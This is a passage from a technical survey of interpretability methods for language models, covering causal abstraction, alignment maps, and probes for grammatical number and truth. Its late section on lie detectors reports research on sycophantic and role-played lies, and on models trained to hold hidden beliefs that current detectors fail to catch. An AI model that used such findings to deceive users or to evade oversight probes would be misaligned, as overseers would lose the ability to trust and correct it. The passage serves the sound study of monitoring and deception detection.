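The letter is easy to transfer. Once a layer encodes it, swapping the whole activation transfers it too, so a score of 100 is weak evidence for the method. Transferring only the position is harder. Suppose the base prompt labels its options X, C, P and A, and the source prompt labels them K, B, Q and D, with the fourth option correct in the source. Swapping only the position should make the model answer "A". Swapping the whole activation probably transfers the letter "D" as well, which would explain its lower score.

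No method finds the carry reliably. The models may add without using a carry, or they may store it somewhere these methods don't test. The results also depend on the scoring rule. At one layer of another model, Gemma-2-2b, Muratore and Mathis's swap produced the expected sum in 46.3% of tests. When they compared only two sums, one with the carry and one without, the model ranked the expected one higher in 71.3% of tests. The swap often changed the carry, but the model wrote a number that was neither sum. The arithmetic scores should also be treated with some caution because they differ between published versions of the benchmark.

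*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entries to the benchmark's causal-variable track that used non-linear functions made substantial gains over linear methods. Higher scores are not necessarily better evidence, because a completely unrestricted map can provably align almost any network with any algorithm that solves the same task.

### Leaving out the algorithm

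Muratore and Mathis point out that IIA uses only the algorithm's output after an intervention, not the steps that led to it. Two algorithms that predict the same outputs for all the tested swaps therefore get the same score, even if their internal steps are very different. To test a hypothesis about the whole computation, a researcher has to intervene on every variable the hypothesis names, including on several at once.

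Muratore and Mathis conclude, more practically, that a researcher looking for one variable does not need the algorithm. She instead writes a "semantic program", which lists the answers the variable can produce and gives a rule for how a swap should change them. For the position of the right option, the answers are the four labels in order, and the rule is that the base should take on the source's position. The method runs the unmodified model on the source and records the probability it gives each of the four labels. It then learns a subspace that, when swapped, makes the model give the base's labels the same probabilities, position by position. For example, if the model favours the fourth label on the source, it should favour the base's own fourth label after the swap.

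With equal data and training, this method does about as well as DAS. It needs neither correct answers nor carefully matched pairs. In one experiment on Gemma-2-2b, shuffling which source went with which base lowered the performance of DAS-style training by only 1.34 percentage points. The method did worse than DAS on questions about the attributes of cities, where the model spreads its probability over many answers. When the variable is the carry, listing the possible answers already requires doing the addition. Because the program describes a single variable, success doesn't show how the model computes it.

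Training a subspace on the model's own answers rather than the correct ones has a clear advantage when the model is wrong. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces on 2,241 school science questions, of which Gemma-2-2b answers 79.7% correctly. They then looked at 111 swaps in which the model had got the source question wrong. With a subspace trained on the model's own probabilities, the model gave the source's wrong answer to the base question in 85.9% of cases, compared with 72.1% for a subspace trained on correct answers. The higher rate is better if the aim is to find what the model represents, because a state that carries the model's answer should also carry its mistakes.

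Mistakes also complicate the choice of algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that fits the algorithm for equal pairs except that it treats one unequal pair as equal. The network seems to misrepresent this pair, but a second algorithm with the exception built in would fit the network perfectly. Under that algorithm, the state stands for "equal, or this one pair", so the network makes no mistake. To call the case an error, a researcher has to prefer the simpler algorithm despite its lower IIA. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that simpler algorithms may be the better guide to what a system will do on new inputs.

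Testing on new inputs is also the best protection against a mapping that fits only the examples used to find it. Muratore and Mathis took subspaces for the position of the right option, trained on questions with capital letters as labels, and tested them on other labels without further training. When both the source and the base had lowercase letters, every swap worked. When the source had digits and the base had capital letters, between 92.4% and 95.8% of swaps worked. When the base had digits, the model's answer followed the source in only 45.3% to 49.3% of cases, although the model answers 95.0% of such questions correctly. Subspaces found by DAS behaved the same way. The model evidently chooses digits in some other way, so the claim that it uses this subspace to choose an answer should cover only questions with lettered options.

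## When the test itself produces the result

An interchange intervention can change "waves" to "wave" even if the model does not use the swapped state when it processes ordinary sentences. The alignment map used to locate the state may itself perform the computation. The swap may activate a pathway to the output that is normally inactive, or put the network into a state that no text would produce. Even if none of this happens, a rival explanation may pass the same test. In each case, IIA can be high while the claim about layer 10 is false.

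### When the map does the computing

DAS uses a linear map, which can rotate an activation but not bend it. The definition of causal abstraction is more permissive and accepts any reversible map, meaning any function that turns each activation into a new list of coordinates and can turn those coordinates back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom makes the definition trivial. With a free choice of map, a researcher can perfectly align any algorithm for a task with any network that performs the task. The proof needs five assumptions:

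- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The algorithm's variables fit into the network's layers in the right order, with at least one coordinate per layer left over.
- The network performs the task without error.

Most of these assumptions are mild for language models. For example, the theorem assumes that different inputs produce different activations, and Sutter and colleagues prove that this is almost surely true of transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The handmade network for comparing pairs produces the same hidden values for (0,0,0,1) and (1,1,0,1), so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

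The proof is easiest to follow with an absurd hypothesis. Suppose a model never makes agreement errors, and someone claims that it picks verbs partly by counting letters. The claimed algorithm computes two values, E and M, each directly from the text. E is 1 if the sentence opening has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. M is 1 if E matches the subject's number (1 for singular, 0 for plural) and 0 otherwise. The algorithm writes a singular verb whenever E = M. It always gets the verb right, because E = M exactly when the subject is singular.

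"The man with the children" has 21 letters, so E and M are both 0 and the verb is "waves". "The king with the children" has 22 letters, so E is 1. If a researcher copies E from the second opening into the first, E becomes 1 while M stays at 0, and the algorithm predicts "wave". No sensible account of agreement would predict a plural verb, because both subjects are singular. But there is a map under which this intervention makes the network predict "wave" too.

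Texts are countable and real numbers are not, so the map can give every activation a value in each coordinate that no other activation shares. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole opening, and someone who knew the map could work out E, M or anything else about the opening from it. The swap combines the "king" value of one coordinate with the "man" values of the others. No text produces this combination, so the map can turn it back into any unused activation, including one that leads to "wave". The same is true of every other combination that a swap creates. The full proof builds such a map for each layer and uses the leftover coordinates to carry earlier variables forward.

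IIA is then 100%, but only because the map contains the right answer to every test, much as the tape in Block's machine contains a reply to every remark. The network only has to write "wave" when it receives a suitable activation.

A map that exists in theory may be impossible to learn from data, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps. Their non-linear maps were reversible neural networks, which become more powerful as they gain layers. On the task with two pairs of objects, linear maps reproduced the pattern Geiger, Wu and colleagues found, with much lower IIA in the third layer, while non-linear maps had nearly perfect IIA in all three layers. The finding that the two comparisons can be swapped only early in the network therefore depends on using linear maps. Even when the network had random weights, the most powerful map reached more than 80% IIA.

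The other main task was indirect object identification, which Schiffman's models performed when they chose "Mary" over "John". The proposed algorithm's one internal variable records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With random weights, models of every size reached an IIA of 100%. These models can't identify indirect objects, so the skill must have come from the map. The method also found alignments in the trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task, though these were less accurate than those with random weights. These results go beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that perform the task.

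Training affects how simple the map can be. The largest model began to learn the task around step 3,000. A non-linear map with eight layers was nearly perfect at every step, including before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on, and linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, roughly in line with the model's own performance.

Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss information that the model encodes non-linearly, but those who allow any map can find whatever algorithm they like, and they have no principle for deciding how complex a map may be. Researchers never settled the same question about probes. For language models, the risk of missing something with linear maps is so far mostly hypothetical. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of small recurrent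 networks that encode sequences non-linearly, but of no pretrained large language model in which anyone has shown that a causal variable is encoded non-linearly.

The powerful maps do not always generalize. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on passages with some names and tested it on passages with others, IIA was low. In the main experiments the maps did work on unseen test passages, so an ordinary held-out test set may not reveal this problem. A low score can also mean that the map was too weak. In the equality task, IIA for an algorithm that stores the first object stayed near 50% with every map, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists and further experiments suggested that the network did retain the object.

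### Waking a dormant pathway

The test can produce the result even when the map is required to be linear. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a swap along a single direction can give the predicted output by activating a pathway that is normally inactive in the model.

The problem arises most easily in a model's MLPs. An MLP is a small network within each layer that expands an activation into a longer list of numbers and then projects the list back down to the size of the residual stream. The projection discards many directions in the longer list, so changes along those directions cannot affect the output.

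Suppose two directions in an MLP matter for the test. The value along the first, a, is 2 for singular subjects and −2 for plural ones, but the projection does not pass it on to the later layers. The value along the second, b, reaches those layers, and a negative value makes them favour "wave". But b is 0 for every ordinary sentence, and the model chooses its verb by some other route. A researcher swaps the value along the diagonal between the two directions, v = (1,1)/√2, as DAS would. The base is a singular opening, (2,0), and the source is a plural one, (−2,0). Their values along v are 2/√2 and −2/√2, so the swap adds (−4/√2)v = (−2,−2) to the base.

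| Values swapped | New activation (a, b) | What the later layers receive |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | 0 |
| a only | (−2, 0) | 0 |
| b only | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Both a and b | (−2, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal v | (0, −2) | −2, which favours "wave" |

Swapping the value of a, b or both has no effect. Swapping along the diagonal works because a differs between singular and plural, and b affects the verb. DAS searches for any direction that produces the predicted output, so it can easily select this one.

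Makelov and colleagues found a real case in the indirect object task. DAS identified a direction in an MLP that seemed to encode the position of the names, although an earlier analysis had found that this MLP contributed almost nothing to the task. Makelov and colleagues also found the effect in factual recall, and showed that swapping one direction there is approximately equivalent to a popular method of editing what a model knows. Such edits may therefore also work by activating a dormant pathway, which could explain why other researchers found that they work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

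Alternatively, the MLP might really contain two subspaces that carry the variable and whose effects normally cancel, and the swap might stop them cancelling by changing only one. Makelov and colleagues accept that this could sometimes happen, but they doubt that it is the general explanation, because their results suggest that such a pair would exist in nearly every MLP between two components that communicate.

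Wu, Geiger and others published a reply in 2024. Sutter and colleagues summarise it as arguing that the illusions may be artefacts of how the method is evaluated, and that whether they are illusions depends on the definition of causality. Jørgensen and co-authors also made the second point in 2025. The two sides overlap, since Geiger is also an author of the 2024 version of the paper by Makelov and colleagues.

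If a cause is anything whose alteration would change the output, then the diagonal in the example does count as a cause of the verb. But the claim about layer 10 is about how the model picks verbs when nobody intervenes. In the example, the later layers receive the same value, 0, from singular and plural openings, so "illusion" is the right word for that claim.

The example also suggests how to detect the problem. A researcher can remove the part of the direction that the projection ignores and repeat the swap with what remains. If the effect disappears, the ignored part was supplying the difference between singular and plural. It isn't enough to require, as Solinsky and Pakhomov do for features, that the value along the direction differ between singular and plural subjects without intervention, because the diagonal meets that requirement through a alone.

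Another check is to swap the whole MLP activation between two openings that differ only in grammatical number. If swapping a single direction changes the verb but swapping the whole activation does not, a dormant pathway is a likely explanation. Makelov and colleagues also used DAS to find a direction for the position of the names that did play a role in the model's computation, and confirmed it with further experiments on the mechanism. They argue that swaps in the residual stream are less prone to the illusion than swaps inside MLPs, which is some reassurance about layer 10.

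### Activations that no text produces

In the example, the swap moved b to a value it never has in ordinary use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that making enough swaps of individual coordinates will almost always produce some unnatural activations.

Suppose a model's ordinary activations for one class of inputs fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1,0) and (0,1) are both on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1,1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. Combining coordinates this way can produce a point outside any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes.

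Something similar could happen with grammatical number. In English text, "man" is never plural, because the plural is "men". If a researcher changes the number in an activation but not the noun, the upper layers receive a plural "man". The more precisely an intervention targets one property, the more likely it is to create combinations like this. Swapping the whole activation avoids the problem at that position, because some text did produce the new activation, but it may not fit the activations at the other words' positions.

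Grant and colleagues measured the effect for three methods: moving activations along the average difference between two groups, replacing them with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping subspaces using the form of DAS that Wu and colleagues applied to Alpaca. In every case, the altered activations lay further from ordinary activations than ordinary activations lay from one another. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the methods invalid or their conclusions wrong.

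Whether it matters depends on what the later layers do with the difference. If the next step multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and the swap adds an unnatural component v for which Wv = 0, then

W(h + v) = Wh

and the output of that step is the same as it would have been without v. Grant and colleagues extend the idea to all the computation that follows a layer. An unnatural component that never affects the output is harmless to a claim about the output, but it could still mislead someone who studies the layers in between.

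An unnatural activation can be harmful in two ways. It can trigger a hidden pathway that happens to give the predicted output, so the test appears to confirm the hypothesis. It can also change behaviour in ways the test doesn't measure. For instance, a swap might change "waves" to "wave" as predicted but also make the model write nonsense two sentences later, which a test that scored only the verb would miss.

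Makelov's dormant pathway is an example of the first form. By definition, activations hardly vary along a dormant direction between ordinary inputs, so any large movement along it is a divergence. Strong steering may cause the same problem, and Grant and colleagues cite experiments that multiplied feature values by up to 15.

To address this, Grant and colleagues add a term to the alignment map's training objective that keeps altered activations close to ordinary ones. In the Alpaca experiment, this reduced the divergence without lowering intervention accuracy. A version applied only to task-relevant directions made interventions work better on unfamiliar inputs, though only in artificial tasks. Grant and colleagues call the method an initial step. It reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and an activation close to ordinary ones can still lie on the wrong side of a boundary that later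 layers are sensitive to.

### Different explanations with the same score

A test without any of these faults can still fail to single out one explanation. According to Sutter and colleagues, Méloux and co-authors showed in 2025 that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with different subspaces of it.

This doesn't require an elaborate map. In the earlier task with two pairs, with objects written as 0 and 1, the original algorithm compares x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄, while a rival algorithm compares x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄. Each then checks whether its two results agree. Both give the same answer for all 16 inputs, because both answer 1 exactly when the number of 1s is even.

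Suppose a network's first hidden layer only copies the four inputs, and later layers compute the answer. Replacing the copies of x₁ and x₂ with those from another input has exactly the effect that the original algorithm predicts for its first comparison, and replacing x₁ and x₃ has exactly the effect that the rival predicts for its own. Both algorithms pass all 256 tests, even though the layer makes neither comparison. A researcher who tested only one algorithm would report a perfect IIA and wrongly conclude that the layer stores the result of that algorithm's comparison.

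In this case, we can find out by swapping x₁ alone. That swap also has a predictable effect, so the supposed comparison is actually two separate objects, just as BERT's "taxi implies car" turned out to be two separate words. In general, researchers can only test the rival interpretations they have thought of. If two interpretations fit the results, it is more accurate to say that the network is consistent with both than to report only the one the experiment was designed to find.

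The same applies to locations. If pythia-1b carried grammatical number to the verb by two routes, a successful test of one route would show that it is a mechanism for agreement, but not that it is the only one.

### Restricting maps and predicting new cases

Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps when there is reason to think the model encodes the variable linearly, and otherwise balancing a map's accuracy against its complexity. A researcher could report IIA for several maps of increasing power, on both the trained model and a copy with random weights. The evidence for a variable is much stronger if a linear map finds it only in the trained model than if finding it takes a map with eight non-linear layers, which also finds it in the random copy.

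Geiger, Harding and Icard compare the theorem with arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on loose definitions, nearly any physical system runs nearly any program. They are willing to accept the theorem's conclusion for a minimal notion of implementation, because a researcher can use even a contrived map to control the network in the way the algorithm describes. But they deny that every such implementation explains what the network does, because a good explanation should also let a researcher predict what the network will do in new circumstances.

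Their example is a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If the child has learned to compare each pair and then compare the results, the same skill should work with arrows pointing up and down, so a child who fails with arrows never had the general ability. They cite a 2025 study by Huang and co-authors that applies this idea to language models, using only linear maps. Variables that the researchers had located in a model helped predict its behaviour on altered versions of a task, such as the price question with amounts in Turkish lira.

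Prediction seems to be the right standard for a claim about competence, and it fits the results on unseen names. The contrived map for the letter-counting algorithm has a separate entry for each combination of openings, and the theorem does not imply that a map learned from some openings would work on others. But a failure on new inputs can have two causes. The map may have fitted only its training examples, or the model may use a different mechanism for the new inputs, as Gemma-2-2b appears to do when the answer options have digits instead of letters. One should therefore first check that the model performs the task on the new inputs. If it does, the claim should cover a narrower range of inputs in either case, and comparing several maps may help to show which cause is responsible.

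The standard also doesn't specify how far an explanation must generalise. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that this depends on what the explanation is for. The claim about pythia-1b covers a stated range of inputs, so the map should at least work on nouns and prepositions that weren't used to train it, and in both word orders.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Some of these failures do less damage if the researcher makes a weaker claim. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability claims often go beyond their evidence. They sort both claims and evidence using Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose rungs, from lowest to highest, are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one.

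A successful probe on layer 10 is evidence of an association, and a successful patch is evidence of an intervention's average effect over the sentences tested. A counterfactual claim is about a single case, for example that the model would have written "wave" after this sentence if the activation had been different. None of these establishes that layer 10 is the only place where the model handles number, or that the result holds for other kinds of sentences.

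Joshi and colleagues add that evidence usually supports a set of explanations, which they call an equivalence class, rather than a single one. The two algorithms for comparing pairs belong to the same class as long as the researcher looks only at outputs and at swaps of the matching pairs of units. Other interventions can distinguish between members of the class, but until someone performs them, the evidence gives no reason to prefer one member over another.

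In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. Common examples were claims, based on patching results, that a component "encodes" something or is "the circuit" for a task. The figure depends on how one reads such wording, which may only be a habit of the field. Joshi and colleagues blame immature terminology rather than unreliable findings.

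Joshi and colleagues' ladder may be too strict about counterfactuals in one respect. Nobody can give the same patient both the drug and the placebo at the same moment, but a researcher can run a network twice on exactly the same sentence, with and without a patch. This makes it easy to check a claim about what one particular activation would have done. Counterfactual claims about meaning are harder to check. "If the model had represented the subject as plural" could describe many different changes to layer 10, including some that no text produces, and they might not all have the same effect. Joshi and colleagues list when patching gives a true counterfactual as a question for further research.

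### Certifying the score

IIA is also an estimate from a limited number of swaps, and researchers often watch the score as it comes in and stop when it looks good. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, July 2026) proposes a statistical procedure that accounts for this. The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the score should cover. The procedure then estimates the average score over them and bounds the error.

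If the number of tests n is fixed in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin of error as

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. For a margin of 5 percentage points and a δ of 5%, this requires 738 tests. The formula doesn't hold for someone who keeps checking and stops at a favourable moment. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which give an interval after every test and have a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true value. One version spreads the 5% risk over all possible stopping points. Another, based on betting, narrows faster when the scores vary little.

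Asiaee tried the method on GPT-2 Small and the indirect object task. Patching a set of 13 attention heads restored an estimated 97.2% of the model's normal preference. The betting version needed 102 tests to certify that the true figure was at least 90%, compared with 1,875 for the version based on Hoeffding's inequality.

The procedure also shows how much a score depends on the choice of interventions. Asiaee kept 256 of the 512 units in a layer of an image classifier and compared the reduced networks with the original under matching swaps. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best reduced network agreed with the original 99.0% of the time. When the chance was 50%, agreement fell to 68.9%.

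Searching for the best layer creates another problem, since the highest of 16 scores is probably partly luck. Asiaee's simplest correction is to divide the accepted risk, δ, by the number of candidates. Someone who tried all 16 layers of pythia-1b before choosing layer 10 would have to use a δ of about 0.3% instead of 5%.

This method does not guard against a bad map or an unnatural activation. Asiaee states that it certifies the estimate, not whether the proposed abstraction captures the causal structure. The perfect scores that Sutter and colleagues obtained from random networks could easily pass certification. The procedure rules out a result due to chance, and the controls below address the other ways a test of layer 10 might mislead.

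| Failure | Symptom | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The map does the computing | IIA is about as high on a copy of the model with random weights, or drops sharply on new nouns | Use the simplest map that works, run it on the random copy, and test it on new nouns and prepositions |
| The swap wakes a dormant pathway | Swapping one direction changes the verb, but swapping the whole component between "man" and "men" does not | Remove the part that later layers ignore, and check that the rest differs between singular and plural subjects without intervention |
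| The swap creates activations that no text produces | Altered activations lie further from ordinary ones than ordinary ones do from each other | Measure the distance, keep altered activations close to ordinary ones when training the map, and check outputs besides the verb |
| Several explanations pass | A rival algorithm or another location scores about as well | Test rivals with the same data and kind of map, look for smaller variables inside the subspace, and report every explanation that survives |

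## Telling the attributed meaning from its rivals, and finding errors

The activations at layer 10 could carry information about grammatical number, change the verb when someone swaps them and pass every control, and still mean something other than "the subject is singular". Philosophers call this difficulty the disjunction problem. Suppose that seeing a horse reliably puts someone in a certain mental state, and that seeing a cow on a dark night reliably puts them in the same state. If a state means whatever reliably causes it, this one means "horse or cow on a dark night", and the person was right both times, even though we would naturally say that they mistook the cow for a horse. The same reasoning can turn any error into a correct use of an odder concept, as it did for the network whose state could have meant "equal, or this one pair".

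No experiment can exclude every such disjunction, because someone can always add another exception after seeing the results, but an experiment can decide between rival meanings that a researcher writes down beforehand. She lists the meanings that fit the evidence so far and finds inputs on which they differ. Then she checks which meaning the state matches on those inputs, and which one the model's behaviour matches after she changes the state. Both checks matter because a state might track the number of the first noun while later layers use it as the number of the subject.

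Grammatical number is an easy case because anyone can write a sentence in which the subject and the first noun differ in number. Truth is much harder to separate from the properties that usually accompany it.

### True, or merely likely

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that seemed to distinguish true sentences from false ones using a model's activations. Their sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but none contained the word "not". Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) report in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that when they added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Training the probes on some other negated sentences did not solve the problem.

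The probes may have been detecting associations between words. "Paris" and "France" are just as closely associated in the false sentence "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes may instead have been detecting how probable a sentence is as text.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built datasets that separate truth from probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. The correlation between truth and log probability was 0.85 across their ordinary statements about cities and −0.63 across the negated versions. For statements about what Spanish words mean, the two figures were 0.95 and −0.89. A state that represented probability would therefore tend to rank false negated statements above true ones. Marks and Tegmark also collected nonfactual text that ended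 in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. A probe trained on this text learns to detect probability but not truth.

To find where LLaMA-2-13B might represent a statement's truth, Marks and Tegmark gave it two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then patched in activations from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Three groups of activations made the answer "TRUE" more likely. The group at the city's name probably identified the city, and the group at the prompt's last token encoded the answer. Marks and Tegmark took the third group, at the end of the statement and its full stop, to represent whether the statement was true.

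Patching alone could not establish this, since its results would fit the meaning "this city and this country go together" equally well. The evidence from other statements was mixed. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in one direction, and those of the form "x is smaller than y" separated in the opposite direction. A state meaning "the first number is larger" would produce this pattern. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds of statement separated along a common direction, and Marks and Tegmark conclude that larger models represent truth more abstractly.

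They also changed the activations and got models to treat false statements as true and true ones as false. The most effective direction ran from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones. Directions found by logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, classified statements about as well but had less effect on the output. One reason may be that logistic regression tilts its direction to avoid interference from other features, which improves classification but can move the direction away from the one the model uses.

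### What would make it a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that a state should meet to count as the model's belief about a sentence: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the state is right about most of the things the model can be expected to know. A model's beliefs can explain why it performs well only if most of them are true. But researchers can test for accuracy only on settled questions, where many other properties coincide with truth. Herrmann and Levinstein's examples include being true and easy to verify online, being true and believed by most Westerners, and being accepted by the scientific community.

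Coherence means that a sentence and its negation get opposite values, that rephrasing a sentence makes no difference, and that the values of compound sentences fit those of their parts. A researcher can test this without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be either even or odd. Coherence alone is too weak a test, because what most Westerners believe may also be roughly coherent.

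Uniformity means that the same way of reading the state works across domains, such as cities, numbers and job applicants. Herrmann and Levinstein say this requirement is partly practical. A model that tracked truth differently in each domain would have beliefs in some sense, but researchers could not use what they learned in one domain to read its beliefs in another.

Use means that the model relies on the state in the way one relies on a belief. This is harder to test for a representation of truth than for one of grammatical number, where changing a noun's number should change the verb. The effect of changing a belief is less clear because it depends on the model's goal. A model trying to deceive and a model trying to inform would both do better with true beliefs, but they would behave very differently. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest giving the model a practical problem, such as whether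 someone going out in the rain should take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If pushing the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity makes the model recommend the newspaper, it was probably using that state as a belief.

### How far a truth direction reaches

Most of the research since then concerns uniformity. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" classified such statements almost perfectly from layer 4. But between layers 4 and 10 they got negated statements almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0, where 0.5 is chance. Probes with the same training handled both kinds of statement only in the middle layers. A researcher who tested only affirmative sentences at layer 7 would have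 mistakenly reported a truth direction there.

Probes also failed on statements that take several steps to check, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. Poulis and colleagues labelled the statements by whether they were true and did not examine the models' answers, so the model may have been uncertain about many of them. But the AUROC of 0.82 shows that the model's representations contained some information about the statements' truth that the first probe missed.

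The truth direction also depends on the wording of the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before the simple factual statements, the best direction became almost perpendicular to the one they had found without it. A claim about a model's "truth direction" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the layer, the kind of statement and the prompt.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can have both general and specific truth directions. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But the probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lie. In one, the model changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the other,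 the prompt told the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement violated the user's expectations and counted as a lie.

The labels for this second kind of lie reverse literal truth, so a probe that tracked literal truth should score near 0, and one that tracked the user's expectations should score near 1. These probes scored 0.55, so they seem to have tracked neither consistently.

A probe trained on all the datasets at once did well on all of them, which Ying and colleagues take as evidence that general truth directions exist. To test whether the model uses such directions, they steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured how far the log probability of the right answer exceeded that of a wrong one. Steering along domain-specific directions increased this difference by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction reduced it by 0.07. Both effects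 are small, since an increase of 0.05 raises the ratio of the two probabilities by only about 5%. The general direction might also have done better on a test that included more than factual questions. On this evidence, though, it meets the standard of uniformity better than the standard of use. One explanation Ying and colleagues offer is that the probe combines several specific directions and only those affect the output.

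von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, come closest to the method of listing rivals. They evaluated eight earlier probes for truth, lies or deception and built three datasets, each of which sets truth against one rival. To separate truth from likelihood, they showed the model a scoring rule that rewards false answers, with examples that followed it, so that a false answer became the more likely continuation. The other two datasets set truth against what a character believes and against compliance with an instruction. Every one of the eight probes failed on at least one dataset.

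| Rival to "this is true" | An input on which they come apart |
|---|---|
| This is probable text | "The city of Paris is not in France", which is probable but false |
| These words belong together | "The city of Paris is not in Australia", which is true although the places have little to do with each other |
| The character I am playing believes this | "7 × 6 = 13", when the model is playing someone who privately believes it |
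| This complies with the instructions | A wrong sum in the square brackets the user asked for, compared with the right sum in round ones |
| This is what the user expects | A true statement from a model told to play a dishonest person |

von Klinski and colleagues also trained a new linear probe on elementary facts, adding answers that conflict with an instruction so that truth and compliance would come apart in training. It passed all three tests. This is good evidence against those three rivals, but not against others that nobody has tested.

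Their work also shows that "true" needs a definition when a model plays a role. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, including answers given in character as flat-earthers, medieval physicians and members of the ruling party in *1984*. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They chose this definition for safety, since a falsehood can mislead a user regardless of why the model produced it. But a model playing a flat-earther could lie by this definition without representing its words as false. In the terms of *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, it might represent "the Earth is flat" as something it supposes for the role.

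Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that appear in their written reasoning and carry over to new tasks. Detectors that read activations or output probabilities performed much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. A language model that judged the written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the beliefs had been chosen for being readable in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

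Training may explain why truth is so hard to separate from its rivals. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, studied a one-layer toy model trained on text in which true statements occur alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. The model first memorised individual facts. Later it began to separate true from false linearly, which helped it to predict what came next. They report evidence of the same pattern in pretrained language models. When true and false statements are grouped this way, information about whether the source is reliable would help with prediction about as much as information about whether a statement is true. The two differ when an otherwise reliable text contains one false sentence, so such texts can be used to test which one the model represents.

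### A word or a concept

Suppose a state is active when a model reads the word "small". The state could represent that English word or the concept of smallness, which French speakers express with "petit". The obvious way to tell which is to change the language.

Anthropic did this with its model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Its researchers first trained a substitute for the model's MLPs, made of sparse features like those an autoencoder finds. For a single prompt, they then traced which features contributed to which others and to the output, and mapped these contributions in an attribution graph. The graph describes the substitute, so they tested the hypotheses it suggested by changing the corresponding features in the original model.

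The researchers prompted the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The graphs suggested that the model combines three parts: the idea of smallness, the operation of finding an opposite, and the language of the answer. Features for the first two were largely shared between the languages. The researchers then replaced the features for each part separately. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", the model gave a synonym in the language of the prompt. Replacing the features for "small" with features for "hot" produced words for "cold" in all three languages. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

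If the features for "hot" stood for the English word, we would have no reason to expect them to produce the French for "cold" in a French sentence. The swap is therefore evidence that they stand for the concept rather than the word. It does not show that the model represents physical size or temperature. A state that meant "any word that translates as 'small'" would pass the same test. Distinguishing that state from one that meant smallness would require tasks that involve size without using any of those words, such as comparing measurements.

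Anthropic's researchers report that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only part of what the model was doing. The result about opposites is evidence only about the prompts it came from, so it does not support a general claim that the model thinks in concepts rather than words.

### Correcting a state

After separating the rival contents, a researcher can ask whether the state is ever wrong. Harding invented the example of a BERT model that rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" because it represents "waltzes" as a verb.

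To test for this, she defines a modify intervention, which moves an activation h towards a chosen answer q. For every plausible probe g, the altered activation a(h) must satisfy

D_KL(q ‖ g(a(h))) < D_KL(q ‖ g(h))

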